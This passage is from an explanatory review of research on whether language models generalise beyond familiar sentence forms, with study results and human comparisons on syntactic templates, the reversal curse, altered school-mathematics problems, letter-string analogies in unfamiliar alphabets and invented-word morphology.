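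People should also answer the same items. If their scores fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the form changed, and a model's fell from 92 to 51, the model's drop of 41 points would be 36 points larger than theirs. Without the human scores, nobody can tell how much of the model's drop comes from the new form being harder to read.

A difference in scores between the two forms can also be due to chance. When a model answers about half of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points. The difference between its scores on two separate sets of 100 then has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14 points either way. Asking the same 100 questions in both forms usually narrows the margin, because a hard question tends to be hard in either form.

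### When a form stands for a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied how a sentence form can become a signal for a particular topic. They worked with syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur often in a body of text. A template is a sentence form with the fixed words taken out. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. They treat "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" as another example of the same template, and found that a model could still answer "France".

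A template becomes a clue to a subject area when it is much more common there than in the training data as a whole. This happens easily in instruction data, because developers often make it by inserting thousands of examples into a few fixed prompts for each task, as they did for the FlanV2 collection. If most questions with a certain template are about countries, naming a country is a good guess whenever the template appears, and training rewards that guess.

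To control this link, Shaib and colleagues built a training set from pairs of names in a database derived from Wikipedia. The pairs belonged to 17 relations, such as country, occupation and genre, in four areas: places, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation had its own template, worded vaguely so that no single word would reveal the subject. The country template, for example, produced "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The set contained 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on it, meaning that they trained existing models further on this small, specialised set. The models had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and all had already been trained on 3 trillion tokens.

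They then tested each pair of names in five wordings. One was the exact wording from training. A second used synonyms ("is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to"), and a third used what they called antonyms ("is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with"). A fourth, "disfluent", put random words into the same template ("operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under"). The last was a paraphrase with a different template. The model had to supply the second name. In half of the comparison the sentence used the wording for the pair's own relation, and in the other half it used the wording for a different relation. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model with instruction training:

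| Wording | Own relation | Another relation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Disfluent | 0.22 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The four cells come from the exact and disfluent rows. The effect of form is 0.92 − 0.51 = 0.41 when the meaning is kept, and almost nothing (0.22 − 0.27 = −0.05) when it is destroyed. The effect of meaning is 0.92 − 0.22 = 0.70 in the expected form and 0.51 − 0.27 = 0.24 otherwise. So form mattered a great deal, but it wasn't enough by itself, because random words in the right arrangement usually failed.

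A comparison within the first column shows sentence-form generalisation more directly. The model's score fell by 0.01 when the old template contained new words, and by 0.17 when a new template kept roughly the old meaning. The paraphrase lowered the smallest model's score by 0.40 and the largest model's by 0.10. Size did not help in the same way when the sentence came from another relation, and the largest model's score fell by 0.54.

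Two features of the materials weaken the conclusion that form can override meaning. The antonym sentence is a double negative. To "lack a superficial detachment" from France is, if anything, to be attached to it, so a score of 0.90 doesn't show that the model ignored the words. The vague wording is a more serious problem, because it leaves the template as the main clue to which relation the sentence is about. When a sentence linked Catalonia with "its corresponding ...", the scorers expected "Spain" and the model wrote "province". In training, that wording had always introduced the kind of thing something was, so "province" was a sensible answer. A person who had studied the same 21,606 sentences might well have given it, but the study has no human comparison. The study shows that a model can learn to treat a grammatical arrangement as a signal and apply it to new words, but not whether the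 arrangement would override the meaning of a clear question, such as "Which country is Paris in?"

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. In one test, they asked the models to label the mood of short messages and replaced the words of the prompt with synonyms. OLMo-2 scored 0.85 with templates that counted as familiar and 0.48 with the others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 with both.

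These gaps probably overstate the usual effect of form. The researchers did not know which templates each model was trained on, so they counted a template as familiar for an item if the model had answered that item correctly with it. They therefore compared prompts similar to ones the model had answered correctly with prompts similar to ones it had answered incorrectly. They also left out items that a model answered correctly with every template, where wording made no difference. The results still show that these models could get an item right in one wording and wrong in another. The researchers also report that this reliance on form can weaken some models' refusals of harmful requests.

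They did not test reasoning models, but *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) did, using plausible and implausible versions of nested sentences. On hard questions about deeply nested sentences, Claude answered 18.0 per cent correctly when the sentences were plausible and 15.6 per cent when they were implausible. With reasoning switched on, it answered 58.8 and 60.8 per cent correctly. On easy questions, reasoning added 13.7 percentage points for plausible sentences and 48.9 for implausible ones, so Claude depended much less on plausibility. In Gemini and DeepSeek, however, reasoning helped more with plausible sentences.

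Wording still had a small effect on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) tested it on the same 256 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, in four forms. GPT-5 judged 93.4 per cent correctly when they contained ordinary words and all of them when they contained long random symbols. The sentence-form account predicts the opposite, since a learner that depends on similarity to familiar sentences should do worse with random symbols. Perhaps the ordinary words brought in beliefs about the world that were irrelevant to the logic.

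### Facts learned in one direction

Reversing a statement changes its form but keeps its meaning. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They wrote 30 versions of each fact, all with the description before the name. The model was right 96.7 per cent of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1 per cent of the time when the question gave the name and asked for the description.

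The researchers also found that when the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name. This makes it unlikely that the model had learned the reversed fact but failed to state it. Larger training sets and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when they reversed the questions it had answered correctly, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence, because the parents are usually much less famous than their children and people would probably show some of the same imbalance. The researchers assumed that a person who learns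 such a fact can reverse it, but they did not test any people.

GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement that was in its prompt, so it had some way of getting from "A is B" to "B is A". But training had not applied it to the facts stored in the model's weights. This is understandable, because training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but doesn't require the network to predict A from B.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of learning with the same data. The researchers either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on the facts about invented celebrities or put all the facts in its prompt. The model then had to choose the right name from four. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on reversed questions was near zero, because it favoured names it had learned to produce in training,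 whatever the description. With the facts in the prompt, its accuracy was nearly perfect.

The gap was smaller when the facts were connected. Models fine-tuned on many linked statements about invented kinds of animals and objects did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other statements supported the reversed ones. In-context learning had little advantage when the only fact given about a category was the larger category it belonged to. The researchers could close most of the gap by having a model write out reversals and other inferences from the training set, then adding these to the data before fine-tuning.

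Changing the training also helps. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping units such as names intact, and the models did far better on reversals. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80 per cent on one reversal task where Llama scored zero.

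But a model that answers in both directions may not have a single representation of the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that Gemma 3, a small Google model from 2025, scored near zero on reversals after ordinary next-token training. They also trained it with parts of each sentence hidden, so that it sometimes had to predict the earlier name from the later one. Its accuracy on the invented celebrities rose to 45.0 per cent. When they never hid the earlier name, accuracy fell back to zero.

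They then compared the network's activity for a fact and for its reverse, and found that the two were far apart. Given the change in activity from one fact to another, a simple classifier could not tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. The network seemed to have stored the fact and its reverse as separate entries. This analysis covers only small models and could have missed a more complicated link between the two, but it suggests that a model can get every cell of the four-cell test right by learning each form separately.

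The reversal curse in present systems is best understood as a limit on how training stores facts. It does not show that models cannot grasp that identity works in both directions. A harness that looks up documents and puts them in the prompt should avoid much of the problem.

### School mathematics with the details changed

The other well-known result comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They gave these to 25 models, along with eight worked examples. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o's loss was negligible. Changing the numbers did more harm than changing the names. The researchers concluded that language models of the time did not reason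 but imitated solutions from their training data.

A model that has learned only sentence forms should cope with a changed name or number, because the change only puts something new into a slot in the form. A model that fails after such a change has either memorised the particular question, which is less abstract than learning a sentence form, or had trouble with the arithmetic, which has little to do with form.

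The researchers also stressed how much scores varied between versions. For Gemma2-9B, the best and worst sets of 100 questions were more than 12 points apart. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model had an 85 per cent chance of solving every question, whatever the names and numbers, the standard deviation for sets of 100 would be about 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 16 points apart. The spread shows that the model made errors, unlike a perfect reasoner, but not that particular names or numbers caused them.

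Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main comparison with 20 of the models, using a statistical analysis that allowed each question its own level of difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models had a significant change in accuracy. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. Once they allowed for the size of the numbers, the change remained significant for only four of those eight models.

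A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model suffered no loss, especially with only 100 original questions. The remaining losses had different causes. The small model phi-2's loss persisted when the prompt's worked examples were in reworded English but disappeared when the model could write a program to do the calculation, which suggests that the problem was arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

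Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a stronger test by adding a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by more than 65 points for the worst-affected model, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also became significantly less accurate. For several models, the loss remained even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause.

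This fits the sentence-form account well, since in school problems a phrase like "but five of them were" usually calls for subtraction. It also fits people's habit of assuming that every number in a problem is there for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect a change of names to affect a pupil who understood mathematics, but they gave neither kind of question to pupils. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant clauses, so their criticism does not undermine this result for the models of 2024.

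Newer models do better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways, including paraphrases, new formats and distracting material. Only GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, collapsed when it had to ignore distractions. The stronger models, among them o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, largely coped with new formats and paraphrases. The prompts differed from those in the earlier studies, so the results are not directly comparable. The models may also have seen the problems in training, because the originals have been public since 2021 and the altered versions since 2024. Still, strong models no longer show the large losses of 2024 on school mathematics.

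### When wording hides an ability

In an informal experiment reported on a forum, someone asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28 per cent of the time when the request was in plain English, 50 per cent when the prompt also contained ten solved examples, and 76 per cent when the request looked like documentation for the programming language Python and had no examples.

The effect of form here is 48 points. A tester who had used only plain English would naturally have concluded that GPT-3 could not sort. But the code-like request contained no extra information about how to sort, so the model must already have had whatever it used, and the plain English wording had failed to elicit it.

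It is less clear how GPT-3 sorted the numbers. The person who ran the experiment thought that it had learned the real pattern of sorting but could not always use it. Another participant in the discussion suspected that it was blending many partly memorised programming tutorials, which tend to include short lists of small numbers in sorted and unsorted order. A test with five small numbers can't distinguish between these explanations. If GPT-3 had learned a real sorting rule, it should also be able to sort longer lists, larger numbers and words in alphabetical order, apart from occasional slips, whereas if it was blending tutorials, it should fail soon after the lists stop resembling the ones in them.

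An unfamiliar form can also add a second task to the one being tested. When Długosz and colleagues changed the layout of the worked examples in their prompts, Meta's Llama-3-8B often gave no answer. Counting this failure to handle the layout as a failure of mathematics would exaggerate the effect of form. The same researchers cite work in which changing letter case or a separator drastically altered models' answers, though neither change gives a sentence a new form in the sense used here. A tester should therefore use several unfamiliar forms and examine the kinds of error as well as the number.

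A test can also overstate how well a model generalises, for instance when the training data contain paraphrases of the test questions. An answer to a nonsensical question doesn't always show that the model misread it. Someone who reads "Where is Paris undefined?" may assume that it contains a slip and reply "France", and a model trained to be helpful may do the same. Changed sentences that have their own correct answer, like those about the nurse and the baker, avoid this problem.

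Sentence form affects people too. The four-year-olds needed nouns in order to match objects by kind, and adults get lost in nested clauses. An effect of form in a language model therefore means little until we know its size and have tested people on the same items. A gap of a few points, like GPT-5's on the syllogisms, is compatible with a general rule and some interference. GPT-3's 96.6-point gap on reversed facts is far too large for that explanation, though the model could still reverse a fact once it was in the prompt.

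## Testing a known rule in unfamiliar material

Rewording a question shows whether a model depends on the form of a sentence, but not whether it can apply a rule beyond the letters, numbers or objects from which it learned the rule. To check this, testers keep the rule and the wording and replace the material. A sharp fall in accuracy would suggest that the model's abstraction is limited to the kind of material it learned from.

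### Comparing each solver with itself

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on altered versions of many kinds of familiar task. One was arithmetic in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 5 + 6 is written as 12. Carrying works as it does in ordinary addition, but text contains far fewer examples in base 9. The four models, including GPT-4, did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but worse than on the ordinary versions, so they probably relied at least partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions.

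As with a change of wording, the tester calculates how far each solver's accuracy drops from the familiar version to the new one. People also make more mistakes in base 9, so only the part of a model's drop that exceeds the human drop counts against it. Raw scores can mislead because solvers start from different levels. A child who solves 62 per cent of puzzles in both familiar and new material has fully transferred the rule, while a model that falls from 85 to 48 per cent has not. The tester also has to check that the solver understood the new conditions, for instance by asking it for the next letter in a rearranged alphabet.

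### One puzzle in three alphabets

The best-known tests of this kind use letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s as a miniature world for studying analogy. They require almost no knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave such puzzles to children, adults and language models in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented "alphabet" of keyboard symbols that begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. This is the first puzzle in each:

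| Alphabet | Example | Question | Usual answer | Literal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | `a b` → `a c` | `g h` → ? | `g i` | `g c` |
| Greek | `α β` → `α γ` | `ζ η` → ? | `ζ θ` | `ζ γ` |
| Symbols | `* @` → `* %` | `~ $` → ? | `~ {` | `~ %` |

The usual answer replaces the last item with the next one in the alphabet. The literal answer copies the replacement from the example, so it treats `c` as fixed where the usual rule has a variable. This reading of the puzzle is legitimate, but people rarely choose it.

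Each alphabet had five puzzles, built from a few simple rules: taking the next letter, the previous letter or the letter two places on, or doubling a letter. In the hardest puzzle, `c d` changes to `b d` and the solver has to change `m m n n` to `l l n n`. The researchers treated Greek as near transfer, because its letters look somewhat like Latin ones, and the symbols as far transfer.

The participants were 42 children aged 7 to 9 from a Dutch Montessori school and 62 adults recruited online. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemma-2 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. Each model did the test about 55 times, with the letters shifted along the alphabet so that the runs differed. The table gives the average proportion of correct answers:

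| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Drop, Latin to symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| Children | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

With Latin letters, GPT-4o did almost as well as the adults and much better than the children. Every model did significantly worse with Greek letters, and worse still with symbols. The children improved slightly, though this could easily be chance. GPT-4o's performance dropped by 0.42 relative to the children's.

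Practice may have helped people, because the same rules came in the same order in each alphabet. The models had a similar opportunity, since each prompt contained the earlier puzzles and the model's own answers, including its mistakes. In a smaller check with symbols, Llama scored 0.20 with this history and 0.43 without it, while Claude scored 0.40 with it and 0.20 without. The drop from Latin to symbols appeared both with and without the history.

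The University of Amsterdam's press release *An 8 year old defeats AI* (December 2025) gave the result as 67 per cent for children and 34 per cent for AI. Both scores are for symbols only, and the 34 per cent is the average of the four models. The press release called them "today's leading AI models", although all four dated from 2024 and none was a reasoning model. The journal version by Stevenson and colleagues (2026) reports the same four models.

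### Where the models went wrong

A model that cannot find the next symbol in a list will fail these puzzles even if it understands the analogy. Stevenson and colleagues therefore showed each model an alphabet and asked which item came one or two places before or after a given one. All the models did better at one place than at two. Claude did well in all three alphabets, so trouble finding neighbours doesn't explain its drop on the analogies. GPT-4o did well in Latin and Greek, yet its analogy score fell by 0.22 from Latin to Greek. Llama failed with symbols in both tasks, so trouble finding neighbours may explain much of its drop.

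The researchers also tested each rule separately. The models could apply every rule in the Latin alphabet, and they could double a letter or symbol in any alphabet. With symbols, they had trouble finding the previous item or the item two places ahead. Those rules require knowing the alphabet's order, but doubling doesn't. The models therefore had at least one rule that worked with any material, and others that worked reliably only in an order they already knew.

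A further check supports this reading, although its samples were small. Unicode, the standard that computers use to store text, gives every character a number, and the invented alphabet did not follow that numbering. When the researchers rearranged the symbols into Unicode order, Claude's score rose from 0.40 to 0.72, the same as its Greek score in that check. Gemma's score rose from 0.04 to 0.36, but GPT-4o did not improve and Llama's small gain could be due to chance. Text about computing contains lists of characters in Unicode order, so Claude may have been using an order that appeared in its training data.

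The mistakes also differed. Neither adults nor children gave literal answers such as `g c`, but these made up 13 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 21 per cent of Gemma's. Counting them as correct would raise GPT-4o's overall score from 0.65 to 0.78, above the children's 0.66. The published figures don't break down the literal answers by alphabet. If most occurred in the symbol alphabet, they would account for much of the drop in GPT-4o's and Gemma's scores. Llama gave too few literal answers to explain its own drop.

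Children's wrong answers were further from the expected ones. Three children changed `m m n n` to `m m`, while six runs of GPT-4o gave `l m m n`, which has two of the four letters right. A half-right answer suggests partial use of the rule, but a system that is good at producing strings that look right could also give one.

The test has several limits besides the age of the models:

- The software cut off every answer after ten tokens, so the models could not write out any reasoning. Children and adults could take as long as they liked to think.
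- Only the models received a worked example (`a` changes to `b`, so `j` changes to `k`). This favoured the models and cannot explain their drop.
- People saw Greek letters, but the models saw their names, such as "alpha" and "beta". The names do not look like Latin letters, and their order is probably familiar to a model and new to a child. "Near transfer" therefore meant different things for the two groups.
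- The printed list of symbols doesn't match the answer key. Three of the five expected answers fit only a list without `?` and with `)` at the end. Adults scored 0.89, so they almost certainly saw a list that matched the key. If the models did not, their symbol scores are too low.

The mismatch in the list cannot explain the drop in Greek, and earlier studies with other alphabets had found the same weakness. Researchers already disagreed about whether it was a weakness in analogy.

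### The argument over shuffled alphabets

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu started the argument with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023). They gave GPT-3 letter strings, word analogies, stories and grids of digits. On most types of letter-string puzzle, it did better than the average of 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some puzzles required applying a change in letters to concepts, such as "`a b c` changes to `a b d`, so what does `cold cool warm` change to?". GPT-3 had no special training for these tasks, and the researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it.

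Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, doubted that the puzzles were new to GPT-3, since many web pages discuss letter-string analogies. They shuffled the alphabet into an order beginning `x y l k w b f z t n j r` and used steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 then got less than 10 per cent right on four of the six types of puzzle. It still did well at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, where the answer contains only letters already in the puzzle. The 121 students tested at the University of Washington did about as well as before.

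Hodel and West had changed the alphabet and the size of the step together. When they changed only the alphabet, GPT-3 kept at least 30 per cent of its original accuracy on all but one type of problem. They concluded from this that it could handle the new alphabet. But their threshold allows a loss of up to 70 per cent, so GPT-3 may still have had trouble with the alphabet itself.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested 263 people alongside GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75 per cent correct across all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45 per cent. People did about equally well whichever alphabet they were given, while the models did worse when it was altered, especially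 with symbols.

People were less consistent on harder puzzles. When a puzzle required a further step, such as applying a change in letters to numbers or to a string in reverse order, people's average accuracy fell to 36 per cent and GPT-4's to 27 per cent. People's accuracy on these puzzles also fell substantially when the puzzles used symbols. People's advantage over models in robustness is therefore clearest on easy analogies.

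Lewis and Mitchell also tested the grids of digits, in which the solver fills in a missing entry by finding the pattern in the rows and columns. GPT-4 got 81 per cent right with digits and 79 per cent with arbitrary symbols, so it applied the relations almost as well to the symbols. The symbol version left out grids in which numbers rise or fall, because the symbols had no order. When the missing entry was no longer always in the bottom right corner, however, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 48 per cent, while people's rose from 72 to 77 per cent. GPT-4 correctly identified the gap's position in nine trials out of nine. It seems to have depended on the answer coming last, as it does when a model continues a text.

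In two studies, models from 2023 and 2024 could apply relations such as repetition and set membership to arbitrary symbols, but they had trouble when they had to use a new ordering of the symbols. The studies' headline results don't show this difference.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the obstacle was counting. Solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires working out how far apart two letters are, and language models of the time were bad at counting items in a list. The researchers therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They gave it only the alphabet and the puzzle, without suggesting that it use code or attend to the positions of letters.

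In one example, `q a h v` changes to `q a h m` and the solver has to change `k w b f` in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program that looked up each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet. The first string became 12, 13, 14, 15 and the second 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 then wrote that the rule was to keep the first three letters and move the last one two places on. It applied this with more code and correctly answered `k w b t`.

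When GPT-4 could run code, it solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58 per cent), which did not differ significantly from people's accuracy. In the final version of their paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report an accuracy of 21.7 per cent without code. When they told the version with the code tool not to use it, it scored 22.5 per cent, so the improvement came from running code and not from another difference in the software. Writing out its reasoning without code helped GPT-4 somewhat but left it well below people.

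Contamination is unlikely to explain GPT-4's performance. Hodel and West's puzzles were public before that version of the model finished training, but it did equally well with a second shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues had just made up.

They also asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were in a shuffled alphabet. The distances ranged from two places back to two places forward, and GPT-4 was right 10.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing within that range. This is compatible with Lewis and Mitchell's finding that the GPT models could usually name the next or previous letter in a new alphabet, because a model can do that by finding the given letter in the list and copying its neighbour. Lewis and Mitchell's check did not test whether a model could work out the distance between two letters, which it must do first to solve the analogy.

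Trouble with counting does not explain every failure. On one set of ten puzzles with steps of two, GPT-4 failed nine even though it could run code, because it assumed a step of one without checking. Solving the analogy includes choosing what to measure. Claude's results in the study by Stevenson and colleagues also suggest that counting is not the only difficulty, since it could find items one or two places away and still did worse on the analogies.

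The critics showed that the models did not reliably apply their alphabet rules in a new order when they had to answer immediately, but this does not establish that the models only recalled familiar puzzles. Webb and his colleagues showed that GPT-4 could find the rule in a new alphabet when it had a code tool, but they did not show that the network could do so alone. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) suggests that the failures in new alphabets involve problems with retrieving relevant knowledge, abstracting the relation and re-representing the material. The code experiment suggests that re-representation was the main obstacle, because GPT-4 could usually identify the relation once the letters were converted to numbers.

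This result supports a view between local and general abstraction. GPT-4 had a rule for numbers and used code to turn the unfamiliar letters into numbers so that the rule would apply. Nobody told it to do this, which counts in favour of a general ability. People also solve new problems by recasting them in familiar terms, but they can handle a shuffled alphabet without a computer. The code counts as part of the solver if the question is about the whole system, including its harness, but not if it is about the network alone.

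### What is known about reasoning models

No published study appears to have repeated the letter-string test in unfamiliar alphabets with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Lewis and Mitchell left such models to future work. In May 2026, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* still used Lewis and Mitchell's figures for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare models with people.

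The most recent test with letter strings does not fill the gap, because it covers only small models and the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that, after seeing two examples, two such models could mostly replace the last letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. Replacing the first letter with the previous letter of the alphabet was harder. After two examples, a small Gemma model gave the correct new letter only 23.6 per cent of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter. Going backwards through the alphabet can therefore be difficult for a small model even in familiar material.

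Tests of reasoning models on other analogies measure different things. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 got 89.6 per cent of analogy questions right and Qwen3-235B got 90.5 per cent. These scores give a high baseline but do not measure any drop in accuracy, because they do not compare familiar with unfamiliar material. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles based on Raven's matrices, a non-verbal intelligence test. Their harder version, with longer rules and a wider range of values, tests whether a rule extends to larger cases, but not whether it works in a newly invented order.

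The closest evidence of success is GPT-5's perfect score on syllogisms with random symbols in place of words. But solving a syllogism doesn't require learning a new order, and the earlier models had also done better with relations that didn't depend on one.

Other recent results suggest that far transfer is still difficult. *ARCANA* (Chen and Wang, 2026) presents a set of analogies between situations that look different but share a deeper structure. People solved them reliably, while a range of language models did clearly worse. When a procedure made ordinary models reconsider their concepts and review their answers, they solved several tasks that they had failed when asked directly. Part of the gap therefore came from how the researchers obtained the answers.

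*Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) reports that people who had learned a causal structure in one environment used it immediately to find their first solution in a new one. The AI models either did not transfer the structure or benefited from it only after exploring the new environment. That delayed benefit still counts as transfer, but a system that has to explore before it can use what it knows learns less efficiently than people do.

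People's own far transfer is limited. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) describes a 1980 study in which Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The participants had first read a military story with a solution of the same structure, but few used it unless someone told them it might be relevant. The letter-string puzzles are much easier in this respect, because they present the example and the new case side by side and ask for the same change.

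The 2024 gap is therefore well supported for models that had to answer immediately, but it has not been tested in current reasoning models. It will probably be smaller for them on letter strings, because they can write out the positions of the letters and many can also run code. If a model succeeded with written reasoning alone, that would show that the network can handle a new letter order without outside help. If it succeeded only with code, the explanation that Webb and his colleagues gave for GPT-4 would still hold.

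## Testing with invented words and child-sized training data

By the age of five, a child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words, according to estimates in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026). Large language models learn from trillions of words, and a child hearing 10 million a year would need 100,000 years to hear one trillion. A model may therefore handle a sentence well only because its training data contained hundreds like it, which would be weak evidence that it could generalise from as few words as a child hears.

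Invented words control for part of what a model has already seen in training, but it may still have met the sentence form around them thousands of times. Researchers therefore also train new models on about as much language as a child hears, which limits how often they meet each form.

### Rules or resemblance

The children who said "wugs" in Berko's test could have been applying a rule or copying nouns that sound similar, since both lead to the same plural. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) examines how English turns adjectives into nouns with -ness or -ity, where applying a rule and copying similar words can give different answers. Adjectives in -ish take -ness ("selfishness") and most of those in -able take -ity ("availability"), but adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either ("sensitivity",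 "manipulativeness").

The researchers studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, because its training text is public. For each of the four endings, they generated 50 adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that the training text contained none of these adjectives and neither of the two possible nouns for each. They then used 12 prompts to record which of the two nouns GPT-J assigned a higher probability.

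For comparison, they trained two simpler programs on the adjectives and nouns in the same text. One, a rule learner, builds increasingly general rules from what words have in common and applies the most reliable one that fits. For the invented adjective "pepulative", its best rule was that -ity follows -tive, so it chose "pepulativity".

The other program worked by analogy. It stored every example, formed no rules, and chose an ending by a vote in which closer examples counted for more:

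support for an ending = sum of (similarity × weight) over all stored nouns with that ending.

Here, similarity means how closely the stored noun's adjective resembles the new adjective. The program chooses the ending with more support. Linguists call distinct words types and their occurrences tokens. In the type version, every distinct noun has a weight of 1. In the token version, a noun's weight is the number of times it occurs in the training text.

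The table shows how this works for "pepulative" with only three stored nouns. The first two counts are real, while the similarities and the last row are made up for the example.

| Stored noun | Similarity to "pepulative" | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| manipulativeness | 0.6 | 1,544 |
| manipulativity | 0.6 | 26 |
| another noun in -ity | 0.4 | 100 |

When the program counts types, -ness scores 0.6 and -ity scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so it chooses "pepulativity". When it counts tokens, -ness scores 0.6 × 1,544 = 926.4 and -ity scores 0.6 × 26 + 0.4 × 100 = 55.6, so it chooses "pepulativeness". The full programs gave the same two answers, and GPT-J chose "pepulativeness".

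Across all the invented adjectives, the programs agreed with GPT-J this often (in per cent):

| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The regular endings don't distinguish between the programs. On the variable endings, token-based analogy fits best, but its lead is small. It was significantly better than all three alternatives for -ous, but for -ive its 2.6-point lead over the token-based rule learner was not significant. Guessing would agree with GPT-J about half the time, so even the best program leaves much of the model's behaviour unexplained. The result favours analogy but hardly refutes rules, although Hofmann and colleagues claim that it does.

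They also tested real adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the training text. If GPT-J formed "selfishness" by a rule, they argued, its preference for nouns of that kind should be equally strong whether they were common or rare. It favoured the noun found in the training text more strongly when that noun occurred more than 100 times than when it occurred ten times or fewer. This difference appeared for every ending and every prompt, and was larger for endings whose nouns were more variable. The researchers concluded that GPT-J did not use a rule for any of the endings.

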